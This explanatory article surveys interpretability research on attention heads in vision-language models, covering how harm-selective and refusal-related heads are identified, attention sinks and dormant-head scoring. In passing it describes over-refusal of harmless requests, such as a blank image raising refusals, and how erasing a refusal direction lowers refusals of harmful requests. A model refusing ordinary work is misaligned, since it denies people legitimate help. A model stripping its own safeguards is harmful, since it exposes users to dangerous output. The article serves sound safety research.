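# General-purpose and harm-selective attention heads in multimodal transformers: telling them apart

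## What are attention heads, and what do the two categories claim?

Attention heads are small processing units inside transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. A head copies information from some positions in the input to others, and each layer runs many heads in parallel. According to the figures in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the language-model part of InternVL3.5-4B, a small open model that takes text and images, has 36 layers of 32 heads, a total of 1,152. The same part of Google's Gemma-3-4B has 272.

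Researchers have tried to sort these heads by function. Some heads seem to do routine work on every input. Others, which researchers call "safety heads", respond to dangerous requests. The sorting matters to anyone who wants to monitor, change or explain a model's refusals, but it is difficult because "responds to harm" can mean several things.

### One head, step by step

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions, and then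 a feed-forward network (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Take a single head at position *i*. It multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix to get a query, and multiplies the residual stream at every position up to *i* by another matrix to get keys. Where a key lines up with the query, their dot product is large. A function called softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. The head also computes a value vector at each position, which holds the content to copy, and averages the values using the weights. An output matrix then maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds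 it there. In symbols, with $x_j$ for the residual stream at position *j* and $d$ for the length of a query:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

In the formula, the weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head reads from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. This is a problem for anyone who studies heads through attention maps, because a head can put 90% of its weight on the word "poison" and still add almost nothing if its value and output matrices shrink that word's vector to nearly zero. Because the weights always sum to 1, a head must always attend somewhere, so it can be inactive only by writing very little.

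Heads in a layer work independently and their outputs simply add up. This is why experiments on single heads are possible at all: a researcher can isolate one head's term in the sum, measure it or delete it. (The *effects* of deletion need not add up so neatly, since later layers respond to the whole sum.)

Newer designs differ somewhat from this description. In InternVL3.5-4B, the 32 heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads uses the same keys and values but has different queries and output matrices. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, a 2026 model family from Alibaba, as having three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Linear attention keeps a compressed running summary of earlier tokens instead of an explicit weight for each, so a head classification that relies on the formula above applies directly to only about one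 layer in four.

### Where images come in

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder, usually a transformer with its own attention heads, divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A projection converts those vectors to the size the language model uses. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the widely studied LLaVA model, used a single trainable matrix as the projection. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a more recent version, in which a two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token.

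From there on, the image vectors are in the language model's context like those of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL. The same heads apply the same formula to image and text vectors. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the image encoder directly to the first three language-model layers, so some visual information enters the residual stream there without a language-model head moving it.

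The safety studies mostly examine heads in the language model, and mostly at the last position of the prompt. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so this position can draw on the entire prompt, and its vector determines the first output token. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared this choice with alternatives by training simple detectors of malicious prompts on activations from different places in LLaVA. Detectors on the image encoder reached 94% accuracy on MM-SafetyBench, a test set whose harmful and benign items differ only in the image, but only 50%, or chance level, on VLGuard, where the harm may also be in the text. Detectors on language-model heads at the last position reached 95.4% on MM-SafetyBench and 98.4% on VLGuard. Averaging over all prompt positions lowered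 those figures to 67.1% and 90.4%.

So the last position is a good place to find a signal, but a less good place to find where the signal came from. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built matched pairs of inputs that differ only in one word of the request or one small region of the image, with one version safe and the other unsafe. They asked three vision-language models whether each combination of request and image was safe, copied internal states from the safe run into the unsafe run, and recorded how far the verdict moved. The changed word or region carried the verdict in early layers, the text after it did in middle layers, and the final token did only from a certain layer onward. A study that reads only the last position will therefore miss a head that moves hazard information from an image patch to a nearby word, because that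 head acts before that layer and at another position.

### Refusals and how researchers test for them

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple form of refusal training for text-only models, which raises the probability of phrases such as "I cannot" when the request is harmful. The training target covers only the model's output and does not specify which heads, if any, should produce refusals. Trained models also refuse some harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal.

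A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some property of the input. For a head with output vector $a$, the probe learns a weight vector $\theta$ and predicts "harmful" when $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot a)$ exceeds one half. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the head's output contains easily readable information about harm. It gives no evidence that the rest of the model uses that information.

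**Ablation** tests whether a model uses a component by removing or neutralising it and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. Zhou and colleagues tried two versions, one for each half of the attention formula. The first flattens the attention weights, so that the head averages equally over everything before it, and the second shrinks the head's output. Any ablation can cause general damage to a model, so a careful study also ablates random heads. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) compared each intervention with interventions on ten random sets of heads, matched by layer to the heads under study.

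The usual yardstick for ablations is the **attack success rate**, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that receive a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests tested}}$$

The method of judging the answers can change the number a great deal. Zheng and colleagues used keyword matching, which counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, also matched phrases, but added a separate classifier for harmful content because phrase matching doesn't measure whether an answer is coherent or harmful. With keyword matching alone, a broken model that produces gibberish looks unsafe because its answers contain no refusal phrases.

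Arditi and colleagues are also the source of the **refusal direction**. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

They computed such differences at several layers and positions and kept the one that affected refusals most. In 13 open chat models, erasing this direction from the residual stream lowered refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. In the study of heads, the direction is mainly useful for measurement, because the projection of a head's output on $r$ indicates how strongly that head pushes towards refusal.

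A head's score can depend on which refusal direction is used to measure it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed eleven refusal directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline or tends to decline, including unsafe requests, requests beyond its abilities, and benign requests that sound bad. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. *HARC* (2026) also found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge at certain depths, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a head that scores high on one may score low on the other.

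### Two claims, four cases

A **general head** makes a sizeable contribution to the residual stream on nearly all kinds of input, harmful or not. A **harm-selective head** makes a sizeable contribution on harmful content and little or none on anything else. Judging whether a contribution is sizeable requires an activation score, a number for how strongly the head acts on an input. Several scores could be used.

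The harm-selective claim is much more demanding than the general-purpose one because of the words "anything else". Those words cover benign photographs, arithmetic and recipes, but also news reports about crime and questions about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the head is active on even one large category of harmless input, the claim is false.

Two other cases are easy to mistake for it. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10, for four heads and four kinds of input. Here, numbers as a subject stand in for any subject unrelated to harm.

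| Head | Benign, no numbers | Benign, with numbers | Harmful, no numbers | Harmful, with numbers | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | General |
| B | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | Harm-selective |
| C | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | Active on everything, yet separates harmful from benign |
| D | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | Selective for another subject |

If a researcher's harmful prompts happen to mention quantities and the benign ones do not, the researcher sees only the first and last columns of scores, where B and D are identical. Crossing the two properties, as the table does, distinguishes B from D.

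B and C can be confused for a different reason. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, score each head in text-only models by a projection related to the refusal direction, then subtract the head's average on benign inputs and divide by its standard deviation on those inputs. If B's benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 and C's have 0.5, B gets (7 − 1)/1 = 6 on harmful inputs and C gets (8 − 5)/0.5 = 6. This normalisation suits Yin and colleagues' aim of comparing heads that work on different scales, but it removes the one fact that separates B from C, which is how active each head is on benign inputs.

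C can be even harder to spot if it writes a vector of the same length on every input and changes only the vector's direction when the content is harmful. A table of lengths would then show 8 in every column for C, just as it does for A, but a probe could easily tell the inputs apart. Such a head is general, but it is also **harm-informative**, which means that its output differs between harmful and benign inputs, whether or not it is also active on benign ones. Every harm-selective head is harm-informative, but some harm-informative heads, like this one, are not harm-selective.

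A fourth label, **refusal-supporting**, applies to heads whose removal makes the model refuse harmful requests less often. Ablation determines which heads qualify, and no row of the table can show this. Head A could qualify if the model needs it to parse the request. In papers, "safety heads" generally means harm-informative heads, refusal-supporting heads, or both. Zheng and colleagues, for example, select heads by probe accuracy and then test them by ablation. Neither step checks that the heads show little activity on ordinary inputs.

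Some real heads resemble case D. Basile and colleagues approximated each head's output with a small set of directions that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, then ranked heads by how much of their variation the words for a given subject could explain. In Mistral-7B, a text-only model, they found heads whose closest words were months, nationalities, numbers or political names. Reversing the output of 16 heads selected for colour removed almost all colour words from LLaVA's image captions, while a standard caption-quality score stayed above 80% of its original value. These heads are specialised, but explained variation does not show that they are inactive when the subject is absent, so some may be closer to case C, with colours in place of harm.

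### What depends on the answer

For monitoring, the difference is partly one of convenience. Heads like B would allow an alarm based on their activity alone, whereas heads like C need a baseline from benign traffic, which can shift when users switch from holiday photographs to medical scans. D produces false alarms. A detector's success does not show which kind of head it relies on. Yin and colleagues' detector, for example, pools whatever components separate harmful from benign inputs. On Llama-3-8B, its weighted average F1 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) over ten benchmarks was 0.888, compared with 0.797 for checking whether the model refused. This result is strong evidence for harm-informative components, but it doesn't settle whether any of them are harm-selective.

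Mistaking one kind of head for the other matters more when a developer edits the model. A developer who wants to strengthen a safeguard, or protect it while training the model on something new, could adjust a harm-selective head without changing everyday answers. The same change to a head like C alters every answer the model gives. Joad and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they steered the model with whole directions instead of heads. Pushing activations towards refusal along any of the eleven directions increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts.

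A head that carries information about harm may be several steps removed from the refusal itself. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared attention and feed-forward layers in 36 language-model checkpoints. Probes for harmfulness worked better on attention outputs in all 36, with the gains concentrated in early layers. But in all 18 instruction-trained checkpoints, feed-forward layers contributed more of the net refusal signal than attention layers did. This suggests that a harm-informative head often supplies information that other components may or may not turn into a refusal.

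Vision-language models fairly often fail to use the information they have about a hazard when judging whether an image is safe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, and in 61 of them the model had correctly answered a factual question about the hazard. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial reason. In the layers most tied to refusal, harmful words drew 16.2% of the attention to text, while risky visual cues drew 3.0% of the attention to the image. The two shares have different denominators, and an image can fill more than a thousand positions, so the gap is suggestive at best. Attention weights also show only where a head reads from, not what it writes.

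Refusal rates can also change when nothing harmful is present. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) added a blank image to harmless requests, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 27.6 percentage points more of them. A shift along a refusal direction at the last input token, before the model began to answer, accounted for 56% of that change. A head that contributed to this shift would look like part of the model's safety mechanism on any refusal-based score, even though it had responded only to a blank image.

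## What does it mean for a head to fire?

The word "fire" comes from neurons. An artificial neuron has a single activation number, and when that number is zero, the neuron contributes nothing. An attention head has no such number, and because its attention weights must sum to one, its attention map always shows attention somewhere, even on a blank image. Finding a harm-selective head therefore requires another way to tell when a head is idle.

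### How a head does nothing

An inactive head usually attends to a token that has almost nothing to copy. Such a token is called an **attention sink**. It carries little meaning and is usually the first in the sequence. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often draws the largest attention weight in 98% of heads. Punctuation marks can be sinks too. Vision-language models have sinks among both text tokens and image patches, typically patches with little content. A bright spot in a head's attention map may therefore mark a patch, such as empty sky, that contributes nothing to the output.

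Attending to a sink usually has little effect, because training tends to shrink the sink's value vector to nearly zero. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain this as a feedback loop. When a token's value vector is small, attending to it is harmless, so training pushes surplus attention towards it. Once many positions attend to it, the head copies whatever is left in its value vector to all of them, so training shrinks the vector further. They followed this process in OLMo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout training. In one late layer, the average attention on two sink tokens in a short test sentence rose early in training and settled between 0.9 and 1, while the value vectors of those tokens became much shorter than the rest.

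Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink whose value vector is zero, and 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 2. The output has length 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the head instead puts 0.1 on the sink and 0.9 on the token, the output has length 1.8, nine times as much, although neither value vector has changed. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write the general case as a product. With $v_j$ for the vector the head would write if it attended only to token *j*, and a sink value of zero:

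$$h_i = (1 - A_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are the head's attention weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The factor in front acts as a gate that approaches zero as the sink's share of the attention approaches one.

Some newer models have an explicit gate instead. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate factor between 0 and 1, and Fu and colleagues list Qwen3.5 as using the same design. These models have no ordinary first-token sink, so a researcher who identifies idle heads by their attention to the first token could conclude that no head is ever idle.

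Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that sinks are unavoidable in ordinary softmax models for at least one kind of task. The input is a sequence of random vectors with a fixed first token and one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and at every other position it must output zero.

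The proof for a one-layer model is by contradiction. Suppose the model solves the task almost perfectly, yet at some position other than the trigger it puts a good share of its attention on ordinary tokens. Its output there must be close to zero, so its value matrix must shrink those tokens' vectors to almost nothing. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it must output their average and now can't. The model must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position. ReLU attention, which drops the requirement that weights sum to one, can solve the task with no attention on the first token.

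A harm-selective head would be a head of this type whose trigger is harmful content. Ran-Milo's setting is too simple to prove that such a head must show an attention sink on benign inputs. Still, a head that spreads its attention over the words of a harmless recipe is probably outputting information about the recipe, so a researcher should measure its output before calling it selective.

### A head that is active on code and dormant on prose

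Guo and colleagues call a head **active** on a token if it adds substantially to the residual stream there, and **dormant** if it adds very little. They first studied this in a tiny model with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. In its training text, the probabilities for the next character depended only on the current one, except after three trigger characters, which were followed by a copy of the character before them. The head learned to do this copying, and was active on triggers and attended to the sink elsewhere. When they set the head's output to zero, the model did worse than random guessing after triggers but predicted the other characters as well as before.

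They then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 2-7B, a text-only model from Meta, and found a head that was active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. It attended almost entirely to sinks on three random Wikipedia samples, and its attention was spread over the code on three GitHub samples. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token, rose significantly on GitHub sequences and changed very little on Wikipedia sequences. The attention pattern and the effect of removal agree, which is stronger evidence than the attention maps alone.

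The head is a clear example of selectivity unrelated to safety. It comes from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained to refuse requests, so a head can be selective for a subject without safety training. The same is true of a head in Google's Gemma 7B that Ran-Milo discusses, which has a much narrower trigger. It is active on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

"Active on code" is a less precise description than "active on apostrophes", because GitHub files differ from encyclopedia articles in indentation, brackets, vocabulary and many other ways. The experiment doesn't establish which difference the head responds to. Guo and colleagues show two more heads from the same model that are harder to interpret. One is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. The other is active on some inputs and dormant on others, regardless of source, so its trigger must be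 something the researchers did not vary. A comparison of harmful and benign prompts has the same limit, since it can only find differences between the categories the researcher chose.

### Twelve ways to score inactivity

Guo and colleagues examined a few heads closely. To find every inactive head in a model, a researcher needs a score and a threshold. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, proposed a score based on output length. They average the length of a head's output over all tokens in the input, then divide by the average for all heads in the same layer:

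$$s(\text{head}) = \frac{\text{average output length of the head}}{\text{average output length of all heads in its layer}}$$

A threshold of 0.1, for example, marks a head as dormant if its output is less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. An expanded version of the study, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2026), compared this score with 11 others in 14 text-only models. The 12 scores come from six measurements, each used raw and divided by the layer average:

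- the average attention weight on the first token
- how concentrated the head's attention is
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the length of its output averaged over all tokens

To test each score, the researchers zeroed the heads it flagged on each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and recorded whether the model still answered correctly. They varied the threshold to find the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Averaged over the 14 models, that share was 12.18% using the best score for each model and 4.61% using attention to the first token. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the shares were 21.38% and 10.01%.

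This comparison favours the alternatives a little, because it compares the best of 11 scores for each model with only one other score. But the case for output length doesn't depend on that choice, because average output length divided by the layer average was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. The largest gap was in a version of OLMo-2-7B, where attention to the first token identified only 2.14% of heads as removable and output length identified 20.60%. But in Qwen2.5-14B, attention to the first token did slightly better than any other score, at 11.04% compared with 9.88%.

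Attention weights are a poor guide to whether a head is active, partly because the sink is not always the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B uses the second token as its sink, so a head can be idle while paying little attention to the first. Llama 2-7B and OLMo-2-7B split the surplus attention between two sinks. Input length also affects the measure. In three test passages, fewer of OLMo-2-7B's heads counted as inactive by first-token attention as the passage grew, because each position had more tokens to attend to. In vision-language models, an image can add more than a thousand tokens. That alone could reduce attention to the first token, and the head would seem to have become more active because of what the image shows.

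A head labelled inactive on one question in this experiment can still be useful on another. The researchers chose which heads to remove separately for each question, so a head removed on a law question might have stayed in place on a chemistry question. MMLU also measures whether a model picks the right option, not whether it refuses a dangerous request. A harm-selective head should be inactive on most exam questions, as should a code head and any other head whose subject doesn't come up. Inactivity on ordinary text is therefore necessary for the harm-selective label, but weak evidence for it.

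The scores also differed in which heads they flagged as inactive. For each pair of scores, the researchers divided the number of heads flagged by both by the number flagged by either. A result of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the highest they found was 0.58. Agreement with first-token attention was especially low. Apart from its own layer-adjusted version, no score shared more than 19% of its flagged heads with it.

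Changing the dataset can affect which heads are flagged as much as changing the score does. Flagging 15% of heads in the instruction-trained OLMo-2-7B required a first-token attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. The flagged heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. With layer-adjusted output length, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, and the share of flagged heads in each layer was similar across the two datasets.

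Using output length to decide whether a head is active still requires choosing where to measure it and whether to divide by the layer average. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a head's output before the output matrix maps it to the size of the residual stream. Measuring it afterwards changed the total share of removable heads across three models only from 8.60% to 8.29%, but the share for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.54% to 9.04%. Dividing by the layer average makes a head's score depend on the other heads in its layer. A head with output length 0.4 scores 0.5 in a layer that averages 0.8, but only 0.4 in a layer that averages 1.0. With a threshold of 0.45, it would go from active to inactive when the other heads' outputs grew longer, even though its own output had stayed the same.

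### One attention pattern, two computations

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that a strong sink can mean either an idle head, as assumed so far, or an active one. In the idle case, called an adaptive no-op, the head attends to a sink with a value near zero when it has nothing to add, and does useful work on other tokens. In the active case, called broadcast, the sink has a value vector of normal length, and the head copies that vector to many positions at once. Both produce the same bright vertical stripe in an attention map.

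The length of the sink's value vector separates the two cases, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on a sink with value $v_s$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. The other tokens can cancel at most $\epsilon V$ of what the sink contributes, so:

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

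A head counts as silent here if the length of its output is at most 0.2. If the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the sink and no value vector is longer than 2, the other tokens contribute at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the output. The head can then be silent only if the sink's value vector is no longer than (0.2 + 0.2)/0.9, or about 0.44.

Both no-op and broadcast sinks appear in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from Meta. In its largest model, the no-op sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. The broadcast sinks had value vectors of normal length, and the heads attending to them wrote nearly the same vector at every position, differing only in scale. Interventions confirmed the difference. Zeroing a no-op sink's value hardly changed the network's final representation of the image, but replacing that value with an ordinary one changed the representation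 a good deal. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value had a large effect.

Surprisingly, replacing a broadcast sink's value with the one from a different picture changed the final representation much less than inserting an ordinary value did. The heads apparently added much the same vector whatever the image showed. Such a head would count as general if activity were measured by output length, because it is active on every input. But it works more like a fixed offset than a unit that processes the image, and its output may carry little information about any content, harmful or benign.

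These tests used vision transformers, which usually serve as the image encoders in vision-language models and let attention run in both directions. In the language model, tokens can't attend to later ones, so a head that copies a nonzero value from a fixed first token copies the same value for every prompt. The distinction between no-op and broadcast sinks still matters in models with explicit gates. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gated heads, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. If gated language models behave similarly, a sink that remains in one of them is poor evidence that the head is idle.

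### Choosing a measure

"This head fires on harmful content" can mean at least four things. The head's attention may move from an attention sink to other tokens, or its output vector may get longer. The output may also point further along a chosen direction, and several safety studies sort heads this way using the refusal direction. Or the model's answer may change when a researcher removes the head.

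A single head can fall into a different category under each definition of firing. For example, a hypothetical head might put 0.9 of its attention on a zero-valued sink on every input, and the remaining 0.1 on tokens with unusually long value vectors, of length 20. Its output always has length 2. On benign inputs, the output is at right angles to a direction associated with harm. On harmful inputs, it is at 60 degrees to that direction, which gives a projection of 2 × cos 60° = 1. Another head supplies the same information, so removing this one has no effect on refusals.

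| Measure | Benign input | Harmful input | What the head appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the sink | 0.9 | 0.9 | Dormant |
| Output length | 2 | 2 | General |
| Projection on the direction | 0 | 1 | Harm-selective |
| Change in refusals on removal | 0 | 0 | Irrelevant to refusal |

The head is general and harm-informative. The attention row is wrong because it ignores the value vectors. The projection row is accurate about the chosen direction, but it leaves out everything the head writes orthogonal to that direction, which is its whole output on benign inputs. The removal row shows only that the model can do without this head when all the other heads are intact.

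The length of a head's output vector is the natural measure of whether the head is general or harm-selective, because both labels describe how much it contributes. The harm-informative label calls for a projection or a probe instead. For the refusal-supporting label, what we measure after removing a head matters as much as which head we remove. Guo and colleagues measured next-token loss and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured exam accuracy, but a head could affect refusals without affecting either. The result also depends on how we remove the head.

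Averaging any of these measures over too many tokens can mislead. Suppose a head's output has length 1.8 at one dangerous word and 0.2 at the other 199 tokens of a prompt. Its average is 0.208, almost the same as on a prompt without the word, so a score based on the average would miss the head's response. Fu and colleagues average their gate factor over all tokens in a batch and conclude that a fixed subset of heads contributes most of the output while many others are barely active. But an average gate of 0.1 could come from a head that is nearly closed on every token or from one that is fully open on a tenth of them. Measuring only the last token avoids this dilution but misses heads that act earlier in the prompt. A researcher looking for harm-selective heads would do better to record output length at each position and compare the highest values on harmful and benign inputs, treating image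 patches separately from words so that a thousand inactive patches don't obscure an active one.

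## What do heads do when harm is not involved?

By 2019, several years before anyone looked for heads that respond to harm, researchers were working out what individual heads do with ordinary text. Heads with ordinary functions are the comparison group for any claim about safety heads. They don't all appear to be general heads, which are active on every input. Many depend on something specific, such as a repeated phrase or a picture, and seem to do little without it.

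### Position, grammar and repetition

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence. They classified heads by where the largest attention weight fell. A head was positional if that weight fell on the same neighbour, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time. To find syntactic heads, they ran a grammar parser over the sentences and counted how often a head's largest weight connected two related words, such as a verb and its subject. A head qualified only if it clearly beat a rule that always picked the most common distance between such words. Without that comparison, a head that always attends to the next word would count as tracking the link between adjectives and nouns, because English adjectives usually come just before their nouns. They also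 found a head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in a sentence.

Next, they tested how many heads the model needed. They gave each head a gate that could shrink to zero, and continued training the model with a penalty for every open gate. With 38 of the 48 encoder heads closed, translation quality fell by only 0.15 BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. The specialised heads were mostly the last to close.

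Training continued while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over functions from the others. The result therefore doesn't show that the 38 heads had been idle. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from finished models without retraining. They could still remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, a text model from Google, before performance dropped noticeably. Both studies measured average performance on a test set, and a harm-selective head could easily appear dispensable by that measure.

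Early evidence of what a specialised head does when its speciality is absent also came from BERT. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found a head that connects direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy. At other words, the head attends mostly to a separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Changing the amount of attention on that token had little effect on BERT's output, so Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to it when their function does not apply. Guo and colleagues later found the same dormant behaviour in a head that is active on code, but the BERT head switches on and off from one word to the next.

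An **induction head** continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains the name "Amina Okafor" and later the word "Amina" again, the head attends to the token that followed "Amina" the first time and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. The record at "Okafor" therefore contains "Amina", and the induction head's query at the second "Amina" matches it.

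Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by running models on sequences of random tokens that repeat in the same order. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so models can only use the repetition to predict the next token. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and its output made that token more likely. Elhage and colleagues had already observed that when there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token and does nothing.

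So a "linguistic" head may not always be active. A head that attends to the previous token has a target almost everywhere, and one that attends to the rarest word has a target in every sentence. A direct-object head has a target in most sentences, but only at a few words in each, and an induction head may have none in a short prompt. Even for positional heads, the evidence comes from attention weights, which don't show how much a head adds to the residual stream.

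Induction heads could also mislead a search for safety heads, as a head for numbers could. If a researcher compares one-line benign questions with long jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) that repeat their instructions several times, an induction head will appear harm-selective.

### Eight functions in vision-language models

Models that process images need heads for tasks that a translation model doesn't perform. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched for heads behind eight functions at once. Three are mainly visual: perceiving simple features such as colour and position, recognising objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge. The other five are mainly linguistic: extracting information from text, recalling facts, doing mathematics, making inferences and choosing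 between options.

They drew 2,000 questions from nine existing visual reasoning tests and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 break each one into simpler subquestions, each labelled with a single function. After human checks, 1,409 questions with 5,744 subquestions remained. For instance, a question about a table of medical data became four steps: read the numbers from the image, recall the formula, do the arithmetic and pick the matching option.

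To score the heads, Jiang and colleagues ran six small models from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families on the subquestions. A separate language model picked the few most important tokens in each answer, and the researchers averaged each head's output over those tokens. For every head and function, they trained a linear probe to separate correct answers that used that function from correct answers that used the other seven. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads had a probe accuracy above 0.9 for any function. Mathematics and object recognition each accounted for about 2% of heads, and every other function for less than 1%.

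A head can have high probe accuracy for one function and still be active during the other seven. The accuracy may also come from other heads, because each probe received the head's own output together with the average output of all heads in its layer.

Masking is a more direct test. For each function, Jiang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring 10% of heads by scaling their outputs to nearly zero, then compared the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language-model judge marked 65.9% of the mathematics answers correct when random heads were masked and none when the selected heads were masked. For inference, the figures were 85.3% and 1.3%.

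An accuracy of zero is lower than expected if the model had lost only its arithmetic, since it should still get an easy sum right now and then. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a model with its text-understanding heads masked answered "Your answer here", the placeholder from the prompt. That looks more like a general failure to answer questions than the loss of a single skill.

Results for the other models were uneven. On a measure of how closely answers match in wording and meaning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.9% on mathematics with random heads masked and 72.6% with the selected heads masked. The difference between masking selected and random heads was not statistically significant in 11 of the 48 combinations of six models and eight functions. The table shows the effect of masking on two outside tests: object-recognition heads were masked for OK-VQA (general questions about photographs)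 and mathematics heads for Clevr-Math (sums about coloured shapes).

| Model | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after | Clevr-Math before | Clevr-Math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% | 7% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 55% | 70% | 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% | 53% | 93% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n, smaller | 21% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma 3n, larger | 20% | 21% | 14% | 13% |

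Jiang and colleagues call this a significant drop across all models. The numbers support that only for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both tests and InternVL3-8B on the sums. In the other cases, either the heads matter less than their probe scores suggest or other parts of the model can do the same job.

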